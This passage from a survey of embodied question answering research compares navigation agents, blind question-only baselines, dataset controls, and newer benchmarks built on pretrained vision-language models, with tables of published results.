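Das, Gkioxari and colleagues found that agents trained first by copying an expert and then with rewards had nearly double the success rate of agents trained only by copying on some subgoals, in houses the agents had not seen. The master policy's plans overlapped with the expert's by about 48%, although a plan can differ from the expert's and still reach the object.

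They also reran PACMAN on the larger dataset. The table adds the agents that Wu, Jiang and Yang later tested on that dataset, again starting 10, 30 and 50 actions from the target.

| Agent | Distance gained (metres) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACMAN, imitation only | −0.04 / 0.62 / 1.52 | 48.5% / 40.6% / 39.9% |
| PACMAN, then reward | 0.10 / 0.65 / 1.51 | 50.2% / 42.3% / 40.8% |
| Neural modular control, imitation only | −0.29 / 0.73 / 1.21 | 43.1% / 42.0% / 38.7% |
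| Neural modular control, then reward | 0.09 / 1.15 / 1.70 | 53.6% / 46.2% / 44.3% |
| Wu, Jiang and Yang's simple agent | 0.23 / 1.48 / 2.36 | 52.9% / 48.0% / 47.3% |
| The same agent after practice in the test house | 0.19 / 1.53 / 3.39 | 52.2% / 48.9% / 48.8% |

Subgoals alone did not help, since without reward training the modular agent was no better than PACMAN overall. When both agents had reward training, the modular agent's answer accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than PACMAN's from every starting distance. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because with 905 test questions the sampling error on the difference between two such scores is a little over 2 points, and the table gives one score per agent.

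Navigation was still poor. An agent placed fifty actions from the target now started 9.64 metres away, and the modular agent covered 1.70 metres of that distance. The starting distance is more than three times that in the first version, so PACMAN's gain of 1.5 metres in the new version, against 0.1 metres in the first, does not show that it improved.

### A plain agent catches up

Wu, Jiang and Yang tested how well an agent could do without a hierarchy or reinforcement learning. Their agent uses one recurrent network that predicts the next action from the image, the question and the last action, and it learns by copying shortest paths. The answering module is the same as before but trains together with the navigator. It first receives images from the correct route, then more from the route the navigator would have taken as the navigator improves. This prepares it for imperfect views, which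 Das and colleagues had tried to address with rewards.

This simple agent made more progress toward the target than PACMAN or neural modular control from every starting distance, and answered more accurately than either from 30 and 50 actions away. The comparison is inexact because Wu, Jiang and Yang copied the older scores from the earlier papers, and their own agent started slightly farther from the target at 30 and 50 actions (5.39 and 11.01 metres). But a simpler agent also did better in the results in the EQA code notes, where a plain recurrent navigator trained by copying finished 0.75, 4.00 and 8.11 metres from the target, compared with 1.19, 4.25 and 8.12 for PACMAN trained the same way. In the first version, PACMAN had beaten the plain network at all three distances, so its advantage there may have come from the old data or paths rather than from splitting decisions between planner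 and controller.

Wu, Jiang and Yang concluded that finding the way in an unfamiliar house was the bottleneck, and they tried letting the agent practise there before the test. They put five objects that do not occur in the EQA questions (a mailbox, a safe, shoes, a tripod and a cloth) at random places in each test house. The agent then trained on the shortest paths to them, with questions about their colours. A second training term kept it from forgetting what it had learned in other houses:

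L = λ L_d + (1 − λ) L_a

L_a penalises wrong moves on the way to the new objects, and L_d penalises changes in the network's internal state from before practice. Navigation was best with λ at 0.2, which gives most of the weight to the new routes. For agents starting 50 actions away, practice increased the distance gained by 44%, from 2.36 to 3.39 metres. It also changes what the test measures, because the agent no longer has to navigate a house it has never seen.

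Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, less than the sampling error. Better routes seem to have helped the answers very little, which is hard to reconcile with navigation being the bottleneck. When the answering module received the correct route, it answered 58.5% of the test questions correctly, a figure described in the code notes as an upper limit for an agent using this module. The simple agent scored 47.3% from 50 actions away, so perfect navigation would have added about 11 points. The module got the remaining 41.5% of questions wrong even with the right view.

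### Questions about more than one object

In EQA v1, an agent has to find one thing and describe it. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced questions that compare things, such as whether a bedroom's dresser is bigger than the kitchen's oven. Of the six question types, two compare the colours of objects and two compare their sizes, with one type of each for objects in the same room and one for objects in different rooms. The other two compare distances between objects and the sizes of rooms. The dataset has 19,287 questions in 588 of the EQA v1 houses.

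All the answers are yes or no, so a guess is right about half the time and an uneven spread of answers does more harm. Yu, Chen and colleagues therefore raised the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which means a question's more common answer can be correct in at most 68% of houses, compared with 89% at the old threshold. Over the whole test set, always answering "no" scored 53.3%, and systems that received only the question did about as well as guessing.

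PACMAN's answering module could not handle these questions, because by the time the agent reached the oven, the dresser would no longer be in the last five images. The new agent instead breaks the question into steps. For "Is the bathtub the same color as the sink in the bathroom?", it does the following:

1. go to the bathroom;
2. go to the bathtub;
3. record its colour;
4. go to the sink;
5. record its colour;
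6. compare the two colours.

A navigator carries out the "go to" steps, a controller decides when the agent has arrived and which views to keep, and the answering module makes the comparison. Yu, Chen and colleagues report that the full agent beat their baselines on almost every measure of navigation and answering, and that questions were easier when the targets were close to the agent.

Fixed rules turn the question into a plan by reversing the template that generated it, so this step involves no learning and the plan is always correct. When the agent fails, researchers can rule out a misreading of the question as the cause. But hand-written rules then do the same job here as they did in SHRDLU. The agent still has to learn what "bathtub" and "sink" look like and how to reach them, but it never has to work out from the sentence that "same color" calls for a comparison.

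## Can an agent answer correctly without looking?

In the first EQA experiments, PACMAN's answers were about equally good whichever navigator chose the route. That would make sense if the answering module relied mostly on the question. Researchers can test this directly by running a *blind baseline*, a system that receives the question but no images, and seeing how well it scores. Ankesh Anand and colleagues ran several blind baselines on EQA v1 in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018).

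### Blind systems beat most of the agents

The simplest of these systems, *nearest neighbour*, looks up the test question in the training set and gives the answer that was most common there. For example, it answers "What color is the bathtub?" with the most common colour of bathtubs in the training houses. If the question isn't in the training set, the system uses the training question that shares the most words with it. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also occur in training, though about different houses.

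Another system, a *bag of words*, turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists, which discards word order, and feeds the average to a simple classifier. The table shows both systems, PACMAN's question reader trained without images, and two systems that received images from the correct route.

| System | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the dataset | Nothing | 17.2% |
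| PACMAN's question reader | Question | 46.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | Question | 48.5% |
| Bag of words | Question | 50.3% |
| PACMAN's answering module | Question and images from the correct route | 55.9% |
| Bag of words with an image network | Question and images from the correct route | 56.5% |

From 30 and 50 actions away, PACMAN and neural modular control both scored below the nearest-neighbour rule. From 10 actions away, of these, only neural modular control with reward training beat the bag of words. Wu, Jiang and Yang's later, simpler agent also beat the bag of words only from 10 actions away. Its deficit of 2 to 3 points at the longer distances is small enough to be chance, since each score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Neural modular control's 6-point deficit from 50 actions away is probably too large to be chance.

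Anand and colleagues concluded that the agents did not use their surroundings effectively and that seeing them could even hurt performance. This is probably because the answering module had learned only from images on the correct route, so an image of the wrong room can mislead it, a problem that a blind system doesn't have.

The blind systems did better on some types of question than others. The bag of words answered 53% of colour questions and 52% of location questions correctly, but only 9% of preposition questions, such as "What is next to the sofa?" The training data had few preposition questions, and their answers were more evenly spread.

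Wu, Jiang and Yang concluded instead that accuracy alone is not a sufficient measure. They listed the blind system with a navigation score no better than random movement, and recommended that researchers report navigation and accuracy together. Reporting both exposes a system that never moves, but not an agent that walks up to the bathtub and then answers from the question alone. Two separate averages also can't show whether the agent's correct answers came in the episodes where it found the object. In one of their examples, PACMAN answered correctly while still far from the target.

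### What the entropy rule lets through

Das and colleagues had tried to prevent blind guessing by dropping every question whose answers had a normalised entropy below 0.5. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that bathtubs are white in 85% of houses and grey in 15%:

H = −(0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 log₂ 0.15) / log₂ 2

H = (0.85 × 0.234 + 0.15 × 2.737) / 1 = 0.199 + 0.411 = 0.61

The question stays in the dataset, and a system that always answers "white" is right 85% of the time. Other splits show that entropy is a poor guide to how easy a question is to guess. The table assumes the formula counts only the answers that occur.

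| Shares of the possible answers | Normalised entropy | Kept? | Blind guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 1.00 | Yes | 50% |
| 80%, 20% | 0.72 | Yes | 80% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.68 | Yes | 70% |
| 85%, 15% | 0.61 | Yes | 85% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.47 | No | 90% |

The question with an 80–20 split has a higher entropy than the one with four answers, yet it is easier to guess. Entropy depends on the spread of all the answers, while a guesser only needs the most common one. Limiting the share of the most common answer would address the problem more directly.

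Most questions in EQA v1 are less lopsided than the 85–15 example. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, found that a typical question has one answer about as common as all the others combined. For example, half of the bathtubs are grey. This fits the blind scores of around 50%.

Raising the threshold helps, but it also excludes more questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for their yes/no comparisons, which left blind systems at about the level of guessing but removed many of the size comparisons because their answers were too predictable. A bed is always bigger than a cup, for example, and filtering can only keep questions whose answers vary in the available houses.

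### IQUAD: rearranging the kitchen

A researcher who controls the scene can vary the answers instead of discarding questions. Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), in *IQA*, did this in AI2-THOR, where an agent can open fridges, cupboards and microwaves. Their dataset, IQUAD V1, has three types of question:

- existence, such as "Is there an apple in the kitchen?";
- counting, such as "How many forks are present in the scene?", with answers from 0 to 3;
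- spatial relationships, such as "Is there lettuce in the fridge?"

The scenes are 30 kitchens, 25 for training and 5 for testing. Each of the more than 75,000 questions comes with its own arrangement of the movable objects, so no rule such as "apples are always in the fridge" holds. For each question, the program also makes arrangements that lead to every possible answer. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question scores 50%, 25% and 50% on the three types, an average of 41.7%.

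Gordon and colleagues' agent kept a map-like memory of where it had seen things. Using its own object detector in the unfamiliar kitchens, it scored 68% on existence questions, 30% on counting and 59% on spatial questions. A small sample of people scored 90%, 80% and 90%. A simpler reinforcement learning agent, similar in design to the Doom agents, scored no better than guessing, even though the simulator gave it the correct label of every object in view. A blind system would have done as well, so this failure is at least visible in the score.

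The researchers also withheld the question from the part of the agent that decides where to go and what to open, but still gave it to the part that answers. With perfect object labels and route-finding, the agent had scored 89%, 48% and 73%. Without the question to guide its search, it scored 50%, 25% and 50%. Gordon and colleagues explain that an agent has no reason to open the fridge if it doesn't know the question is about the fridge. Without the question, the agent also stopped after 151 steps instead of 619 on existence questions, so stopping too early may explain some of the drop.

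### Removing one input at a time

A blind baseline removes the images. Thomason and colleagues argued that researchers should also remove the language, and they tested each change separately on EQA v1 and IQUAD. They replaced one input with zeros and left the rest of the network unchanged, so that differences in score could not come from differences in network size. To test answering separately from navigation, they gave the answering modules the views along the correct route in EQA v1 and a complete map of the objects in IQUAD.

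| Input to the answering module | EQA v1 | IQUAD, unfamiliar kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Question and correct views or map | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| Correct views or map only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Most common answer | 19.8% | 41.7% |

In IQUAD, neither the question nor the scene was much use alone, but combining them raised the score by 47 points, from 41.7% to 88.3%. The equivalent gain in EQA v1 was only 15 points.

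A system could answer 44% of EQA v1 questions without seeing them when given the correct (oracle) route, because that route ends in front of the object the question is about. If the last images show a large brown sofa in a living room, "brown" and "living room" are both good guesses. An oracle route therefore gives the answering module information that a real agent would have to work out from the words of the question.

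It is also uncertain how much the images help in EQA v1. PACMAN's answering module scored 64.0% on the correct route in Thomason and colleagues' study, 55.9% in Anand and colleagues' study, and 58.5% in the notes that accompany the code. Compared with the same study's question-only version, the images added about 15 points in the first study and 10 in the second. The gain also depends on the blind baseline, since Anand and colleagues found a gain of only 6 points over a bag-of-words model, which was stronger than their question-only version.

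### Does the question change where the agent goes?

Thomason and colleagues found that an embodied question answering (EQA) agent navigated no worse when it never received the question. This counts against Das and colleagues' claim that the agent grounds the question in the route it takes, because such an agent should navigate worse without the question. Starting 30 actions from the target, the full agent stopped 4.17 metres away on average, and the same agent without the question stopped 4.11 metres away. Starting 50 actions away, both stopped at 8.83 metres. Starting 10 actions away, even an agent that received only its own previous action, with no images or question, stopped closer to the target than the full agent (0.89 metres against 0.97).

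These results are strong evidence that this agent had not learned what the words meant for its route. Thomason and colleagues suggest that the connection between a question and the right direction may have been too indirect for the network to learn.

The instruction did matter in a simpler task built from IQUAD, in which the agent had to go to a fridge, a microwave or a garbage can. In kitchens from training, the agent succeeded 78% of the time with the instruction and 36% without it. The 36% is close to the one in three that an agent would score by picking a target at random and always reaching it. In new kitchens, the scores dropped to 18% and 8%, so the agent had learned to use the instruction mostly in kitchens it already knew.

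Thomason and colleagues also tested agents on Room-to-Room, a dataset of route instructions that people wrote for scanned homes. The result depended on how the agent was trained. In *teacher forcing*, the agent moves along the correct route during training, whatever it predicts. In *student forcing*, it follows its own predictions and learns to predict the action that would have put it on the shortest path to the goal. The table gives success rates in homes that did not appear in training.

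| Input to the agent | Teacher forcing | Student forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and images | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction, no images | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images, no instruction | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

For comparison, an agent that picks a random direction and walks up to five steps succeeds 16.3% of the time.

In unfamiliar homes, the best agent without images (22.1%) did as well as the best agent with images (21.8%), so this experiment gives no evidence that images helped there. Images seem to add 8 points with student forcing but do harm with teacher forcing, so a researcher who trained both agents only by student forcing would have concluded that images helped. Images did help in homes from training, where the full agent reached 38.6% and no agent without images did better than 23.0%.

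A blind agent can follow some instructions because they largely describe the movements. It can respond to "walk past the bar and turn right" by going forward for a while and turning right. All the agents also received a signal showing which actions were possible, so they could detect a wall in the way. The routes follow patterns too, such as rarely turning left immediately after a right turn.

### What happens when the images are wrong

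Another way to find out whether a system uses its images is to swap them. Ilinykh, Emampoor and Dobnik (2022), in *Look and Answer the Question*, did this with the version of EQA set in scanned Matterport3D buildings. They trained the standard answering module normally and tested it with different images:

| Images during the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct | 38.0% |
| From a different house or room | 26.6% |
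| Black | 24.6% |
| Random noise | 21.1% |

Ilinykh and colleagues trained a module on questions alone, and it scored 36.2%. They conclude that the model relies mainly on language and that disturbing the images has little effect. The second conclusion seems too strong, because accuracy fell by 11 points when the images came from the wrong place. Compared with the question alone, correct images raised accuracy by less than 2 points and wrong ones lowered it by almost 10, so the model does depend on its images but gains very little from them.

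The swap also supports the explanation for why agents in EQA v1 scored below the blind systems. When an agent stops in the wrong room, its answering module faces much the same problem as a model given Ilinykh and colleagues' swapped images. Their dataset has weaknesses, though, including badly rendered scenes and too many answers of "black" and "brown", and images might play a larger role in a better dataset.

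### Asking every question in two places

Balancing the answers across a whole dataset does not stop blind guessing. Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?*, imagine a dataset in which every environment has dogs and none has cats. If half the questions are about dogs and half about cats, "yes" and "no" are equally common, but a blind system can still answer every question correctly.

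Their dataset, PQB-EQA, pairs each question with two environments in which the correct answers differ. A blind system receives the same words both times. If it gives the answer that is right in the first environment with probability p, it gives the other answer, which is right in the second environment, with probability 1 − p. Its expected score on the pair is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. Knowledge of how the world usually looks therefore cannot raise the expected score above 50%.

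Shelton and colleagues built the environments in Minecraft and included deserts, caves, villages and mansions as well as houses. They collected the questions from people playing cooperative games in which gathering accurate information earned points. One question is whether the houses to the southwest have cobwebs on them. The dataset has 424 combinations of question, environment and answer, and every question has two answer choices.

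OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.7% when given only the question and choices. With screenshots from a person who had played through the environment to find the answer, it scored 82.7%. The gain was about as large on yes-or-no questions as on the others, where the score rose from 50.5% to 86.1%. This is good evidence that a correct answer on this test depends on what the model sees.

The dataset is weaker evidence about acting. People needed to move to answer almost every question, and their recordings contain 279 actions on average, but the model received only the views that a person had already found. Shelton and colleagues left it to later work to test agents that choose their own route. The dataset is also too small for training, and its two-choice format cannot be used to test whether a model would produce the right answer without seeing the options.

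Shelton and colleagues also checked IQUAD and found that only 5 of its 128 questions were equally likely to be true or false. This does not make IQUAD easy to guess, since a question with a 51–49 split would fail the check, and Thomason and colleagues' question-only system gained nothing from whatever imbalance there was. Pairing each question with exactly two answers removes the doubt. This matters more for large language models than for the small networks of 2018, because large language models learn what to expect of the world during pretraining. Text-only ones have also done well on OpenEQA.

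### The same questions with different evidence

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, kept the questions the same and varied only what the answering model received. In each of their 200 test episodes, set in ProcTHOR houses, the agent must go to a target, such as a sink, and then answer multiple-choice questions about what it would have seen on a reference route there, such as which room had a kettle. Random guessing would score 33.0% on the 800 questions.

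The same vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered the questions in five conditions:

| Evidence for the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer choices, without the question | 39.0% |
| Question, choices and the name of the target's room, no images | 45.4% |
| Images that the model collected while choosing its own actions | 45.5% |
| Images from the correct route, replayed in the simulator | 57.4% |
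| Stored images from the correct route | 58.5% |

When the model controlled the agent, the agent did not reach the target in any of the 200 episodes, moved about a metre on average, and got stuck in 172 episodes. In one episode from a pilot run, the agent never left its starting point, yet the model correctly answered that no toilet was visible in the kitchen. A reader who saw only the 45.5% score could mistake the agent for a mediocre one that had explored the house.

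The matching totals of 45.4% and 45.5% hide large differences between types of question, however:

| Type of question | Number | No images | Own images | Replayed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an object still there in another room? | 131 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| How many objects on the whole route? | 120 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| How many rooms did the robot enter? | 116 | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
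| Was an object there? | 113 | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Did an object go out of view? | 102 | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Which room was it? | 80 | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Which object came first? | 73 | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| How many objects? | 65 | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

With its own images, the model did much worse than it did without images on questions about whether an object was there and which room it was in, and much better on whether an object had gone out of view. So the images did change its answers, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

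Garg and colleagues also found faults in the condition that was meant to show the right evidence. For the question about how many rooms the robot entered, the number of images the model received equalled the correct answer in 69 of 116 cases, so counting the images without looking at them would score 59.5%. These questions account for almost half of the gain from replaying the route. Without them, the gain over the blind condition would shrink from 12 points to 7 or 8.

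The replayed route scored so low on questions about an object going out of view because the model received images in which the object was present, but not always the later image in which it was gone. The answer choices alone also revealed much about the correct answer, since the model scored 60% on questions about which object came first without reading the question.

The experiment is weak evidence of what stronger agents can do. The model has only 4 billion parameters, and it saw only the current image when choosing an action, with no record of where it had been. The simulator also ended an episode after eight steps in a row without a change of position, including turns on the spot, so an agent that looked around carefully could run out of steps before it set off. A better navigator might still lose points, because the questions are about the reference route, and an agent that reached the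 sink another way might never pass the kettle.

The blind score also reflects more than guessing from the question, because Garg and colleagues told the model which room the target was in. This probably helped with questions about rooms, where the blind model did as well as the one with the replayed route, although it sometimes mistook the room label for the robot's own location. The researchers ran each condition only once, but a gap of 12 points over 800 questions is far too large to be chance.

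A second agent, which used a model trained for household tasks, did not reach any targets either. It answered only 128 of the 800 questions and got 54 right, which is 42.2% of the questions it answered but 6.8% of all 800.

### A checklist of controls

Before crediting a score to what an agent saw, researchers can run these checks:

1. Train a system on the question alone, and tune it as carefully as the full agent. Include a simple lookup of the most common training answer, which takes minutes to build.
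2. For multiple-choice tests, run the model on the answer choices without the question.
3. Give the agent images without the question or instruction, both when it navigates and when it answers. If its route stays the same, the words are not guiding it.
4. Ask every question in at least two scenes with different correct answers, and put both scenes in the same split.
5. Count how many test questions also occur in training, and report scores on the new ones separately.
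6. Replace the images with ones from another house during the test. Compare the result with a system that never had images, because a large drop alone shows only that wrong images mislead the model.
7. Supply views from a correct route to measure answering apart from navigation. Keep the number of images the same for every question, and check that they contain the evidence for the answer.
8. Report how often the agent reached or saw the target, and give accuracy separately for the episodes in which it did.
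9. Count unanswered questions as wrong, and publish scores for each type of question as well as the total.

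## What do these benchmarks measure now that agents start from pretrained models?

Most of the agents described so far knew no words when they started training. Hermann and colleagues' agent learned its 59 words in simulated rooms and saw pencils only in its episodes. Researchers now build most agents around a pretrained vision-language model, which can name a pencil and describe where people tend to keep one before anyone connects it to a simulator. Several of the systems below combine existing models using ordinary code and written prompts, with no training in the simulated houses.

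Pretraining changes what a score can show. Tests with held-out combinations require researchers to control everything the agent has learned, and they can't withhold "red ladder" from a model trained on a large part of the web. An agent that gets a question about a piano wrong probably knows what a piano looks like, but it may not have found the right room, or may have lost track of what it saw there. Guessing answers without looking at the scene has also become easier, because a language model already knows a lot about houses.

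### OpenEQA: open questions about real rooms

*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay et al., 2024) rebuilt EQA for pretrained models. People watched a video tour of a home or office and wrote questions they might ask an assistant, such as where they had left a paper bag. Two other people checked each question and removed any that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. The remaining 1,636 questions cover seven abilities, including recognising objects, working out directions and using outside knowledge.

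The benchmark has two settings. In the first, the system answers from frames of the recorded tour, as smart glasses might. In the second, which uses the 557 questions set in HM3D scans, the agent starts where the tour started and has to explore the building itself.

Because the answers are free text, a language model marks them. GPT-4 compares each answer with the one a person wrote and gives it a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The score for N questions is

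C = (1/N) Σ (σ_i − 1)/4 × 100%

so a mark of 3 earns half credit. On 300 answers, GPT-4's marks correlated with human markers' at 0.909, about as closely as the human markers agreed with one another. Weaker language models did much worse as markers.

| System | Recorded tour | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4 with text descriptions of the frames | 43.6 | 38.1 |
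| GPT-4 with a list of objects and their positions | 36.5 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4V, which sees the frames | 49.6 | 41.8 |
| People | 86.8 | 85.1 |

GPT-4V, the strongest system, answered a subset of 500 questions. With the recorded tour, it scored 16 points above the blind model. When it had to rely on exploration, its lead shrank to 6 points, which is less than twice the sampling error. The exploring agent visited unexplored areas one after another and received the question only when it had finished, along with frames from many irrelevant rooms, so it could not use the question to decide where to go.

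Some sighted scores also include the blind model's guesses. Systems often replied that they lacked the information to answer, which the benchmark counts as wrong, so Majumdar and colleagues replaced each refusal with the blind model's answer. GPT-4 refused up to 55% of the time when it worked from text descriptions or object lists. GPT-4V refused at most 12% of the time, so this substitution affected its score much less.

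Images helped least with questions about space. Majumdar and colleagues found that the systems did about as well on these as a blind model. Meta's announcement of the benchmark, *OpenEQA* (2024), gives the example of a person who is watching television on the couch and asks which room is directly behind them. The models named rooms more or less at random, even though the tour had passed through the space. Answering requires combining several views into a layout, which a model can fail to do even if it recognises the couch and the television in every frame.

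### What newer models score on the recorded tours

Models have since come much closer to human performance. Al Mdfaa, Lukina and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering*, gave several newer models 32 frames from each tour. Gemini 3 Flash scored 76.8, Qwen 3.5 Plus 74.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.8. On a scale where GPT-4's blind score is 0% and human performance is 100%, GPT-4V reached 30% and Gemini 3 Flash reaches 81%. The blind baseline is probably higher now, since newer models may also guess better, but the comparison includes no blind scores for them. It also has no separate figures for spatial questions, so we can't tell whether the models have learned to work out what is behind the couch.

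A model needs little memory to answer questions about a recorded tour of 32 frames, because it can process all the frames again for each question. This becomes slow as recordings get longer, and Gemini 3 Flash took 10.5 seconds per question even on these short tours. Al Mdfaa and colleagues therefore built a system that processes the video once and stores a written list of its contents. A vision-language model lists the objects in each group of eight frames, with their colour, material, size and relative position. A language model then checks whether each object in a new group is already on the list. To answer a question, the system looks up the relevant entries instead of processing the video again.

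It answers in 0.8 seconds but scores only 55.2 on OpenEQA, so turning the frames into a list loses much of what they showed. Removing the step that recognises repeated objects cut multiple-choice accuracy from 50.0% to 37.2% on the group's own benchmark of longer walks through malls, streets and other places. The percentages fit a set of 86 questions, which would make the drop 11 answers.

The gap between people and models is larger on other tests that use recordings. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), which uses AI agents to construct new benchmarks, reports a mean score of 85.9 for people on its offline questions and 57.7 for GPT-5.5, the best model. A model that scores high on OpenEQA's short tours may therefore still fail other questions about recordings.

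### How a current exploring agent works

When an agent has to find its own evidence, the software around the model decides much of the result. Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues (2026), in *FAST-EQA*, describe a system made entirely of pretrained models and mapping code. Suppose someone asks whether the bedsheets in the master bedroom and the guest bedroom are the same colour. The agent proceeds as follows:

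1. A language model reads the question and lists the rooms to visit (the two bedrooms) and the things to look at (the two bedsheets). If the question doesn't name a room, the model guesses. For a lost blanket it suggests the bedroom and the living room.
2. The agent turns full circle and uses its depth camera to start a map of which spaces are free, which are occupied and which it has yet to see.
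3. The software looks for *frontiers*, the places from which to continue exploring. Most systems use any edge between known and unknown space. FAST-EQA looks for doorways and corridors, which show up on the map as free cells with an obstacle close by on either side. It prefers larger openings and those near unexplored areas.
4. At each stop, a small vision-language model names the rooms in view. If it sees a bedroom through a door, another model marks that part of the image, and the agent heads for the middle of the marked area.
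5. Inside a relevant room, the agent turns full circle again to collect views.
6. The software gives every view a relevance score for each bedsheet and keeps only the few best views of each.
7. GPT-4o looks at the stored views and the current one and decides whether they are enough to answer. If not, the agent goes on exploring, up to a limit that depends on the size of the building.
8. GPT-4o answers from the stored views, with a prompt that tells it to reason step by step.

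The relevance score in step 6 combines two judgements:

relevance = λ × match(view, target) + (1 − λ) × P("yes")

The first score comes from CLIP, a pretrained model that rates how well an image matches a piece of text, here "bedsheet". The second is the probability that the small vision-language model says "yes" when asked whether the view contains enough to answer the question. The weight λ sets the balance between the two scores. With λ at 0.5, a view that scores 0.3 and 0.8 gets 0.55, and a view of the hallway that scores 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.15. If the agent keeps three views of each target, it ends with six images for the two bedsheets, no matter how long it walks.

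PACMAN answered from only its last five frames, so it could not have compared the two rooms. FAST-EQA avoids that limit without any model learning new words.

Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on 100 questions from HM-EQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that a vision-language model wrote about HM3D buildings. The full system answered 76% correctly. It scored 67% with ordinary frontiers in place of doorways, 69% without the CLIP score, and 72% when either the "yes" score or the instruction to reason step by step was removed. With only 100 questions, a 4-point gap could easily be chance, and a 9-point gap is only suggestive. If the doorway effect holds up, the rule about where to walk improved accuracy more than any single change to how the models judged or reasoned about the images.

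### Checking answers against what the agent saw

An agent may answer a question correctly without using anything it learned by exploring. In *Beyond the Destination*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed the EXPRESS-Bench benchmark to detect this. They generated 777 shortest routes through HM3D buildings, and GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and answers from the view at the end of each route. People then removed questions that made no sense or had more than one right answer, leaving 2,044 questions with an average route of 6.6 metres.

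The marker, again a vision-language model, sees the agent's final view as well as its answer. It gives the answer a mark σ from 1 to 5 and a second mark δ for grounding. δ is 1 if the view is relevant and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the view is relevant but the description is wrong, and 0 if the view has nothing to do with the question. The agent earns σ × δ / 5. For a question about a blue towel by the sink, the two benchmarks would give the following credit:

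| Final view | Answer | σ | δ | EXPRESS-Bench | OpenEQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The towel | "Blue" | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| A bedroom wall | "Blue" | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| The towel | "Green" | 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 0% |

PACMAN would have earned its full reward for the lucky guess in the second row. But the rule can deny all credit to an agent that saw the towel, walked on and answered correctly from memory, because the marker checks only the final view.

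Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EviSeek*, ran several agents on EXPRESS-Bench with the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and reported the scores with and without the grounding mark:

| System | Answer only | Answer × grounding | Distance from target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no images | 53.8 | n/a | n/a |
| Simple exploring agent | 40.1 | 19.5 | 6.4 m |
| EviSeek | 63.1 | 41.6 | 6.4 m |
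| Fine-EQA, Jiang and colleagues' own agent | 67.1 | 49.9 | 5.6 m |

The blind model beat the simple exploring agent by almost 14 points, much as the blind systems of 2018 beat PACMAN. The exploring agent also loses more than half of its credit once the marker checks its view. Even the two better agents finished, on average, about a typical route's length from the target. A few runs in which an agent wanders far can raise that average, and many objects are visible from across a room, but these figures give little evidence that the agents walk up to the target.

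If the answer-only score is σ/5, a completely wrong answer still earns 20%, so the blind score of 53.8 corresponds to about 42 on OpenEQA's scale. That is still high for a model that receives no visual input.

### How much does acting add?

EviSeek addresses a common fault of these agents, exploring without a clear target. It first turns the question into a list of things to observe, then plans a subtask for each. It stores only images that serve one of these aims, and answers the question from them.

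Li and colleagues tested it mainly on ESI-Bench, a set of questions in a simulator where the agent can move objects as well as itself. For instance, the agent may have to build a stack of objects to judge whether it will hold. They also gave each model a single image of the scene and no chance to act, which shows how much acting contributes.

| Evidence | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
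| One image, no actions | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| Simple agent that acts | 45.6% | 55.7% |
| EviSeek | 52.7% | 59.3% |

With 3,436 questions, differences this large are not due to chance. Without the list of things to observe, EviSeek's accuracy with Qwen fell to 46.6%, close to the simple agent's, so most of its advantage depends on identifying beforehand what evidence is needed to answer the question.

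The totals combine very different results. With Gemini, EviSeek raised accuracy on putting actions in order from 32.5% to 93.5%, and on the physical behaviour of objects from 40% to 68%. On comparing measurements such as lengths and distances, it scored 44.5%, the same as the model scored from one image and below the simple agent's 52.7%. Counting accuracy remained very poor at 14.4%. Looking more helps much more when the agent can uncover the missing fact than when the model can't extract the quantity from the images it already has.

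### Questions that have no answer

OpenEQA's checkers discarded unanswerable questions, and its scoring treats a refusal as an error, so a system gains by always guessing. For *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed videos of indoor spaces to 50 people and collected 500 questions, of which 32.4% could not be answered properly from the evidence.

AbstainEQA contains 1,636 unanswerable questions written by people, one for each question in OpenEQA. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each system or person declined to answer.

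| Why there is no answer | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several things fit the description | "What is on the white cabinet?" | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| The question assumes something false | The material of a teddy bear that isn't there | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The agent would have to touch something | What is inside a closed box | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The views don't contain the information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
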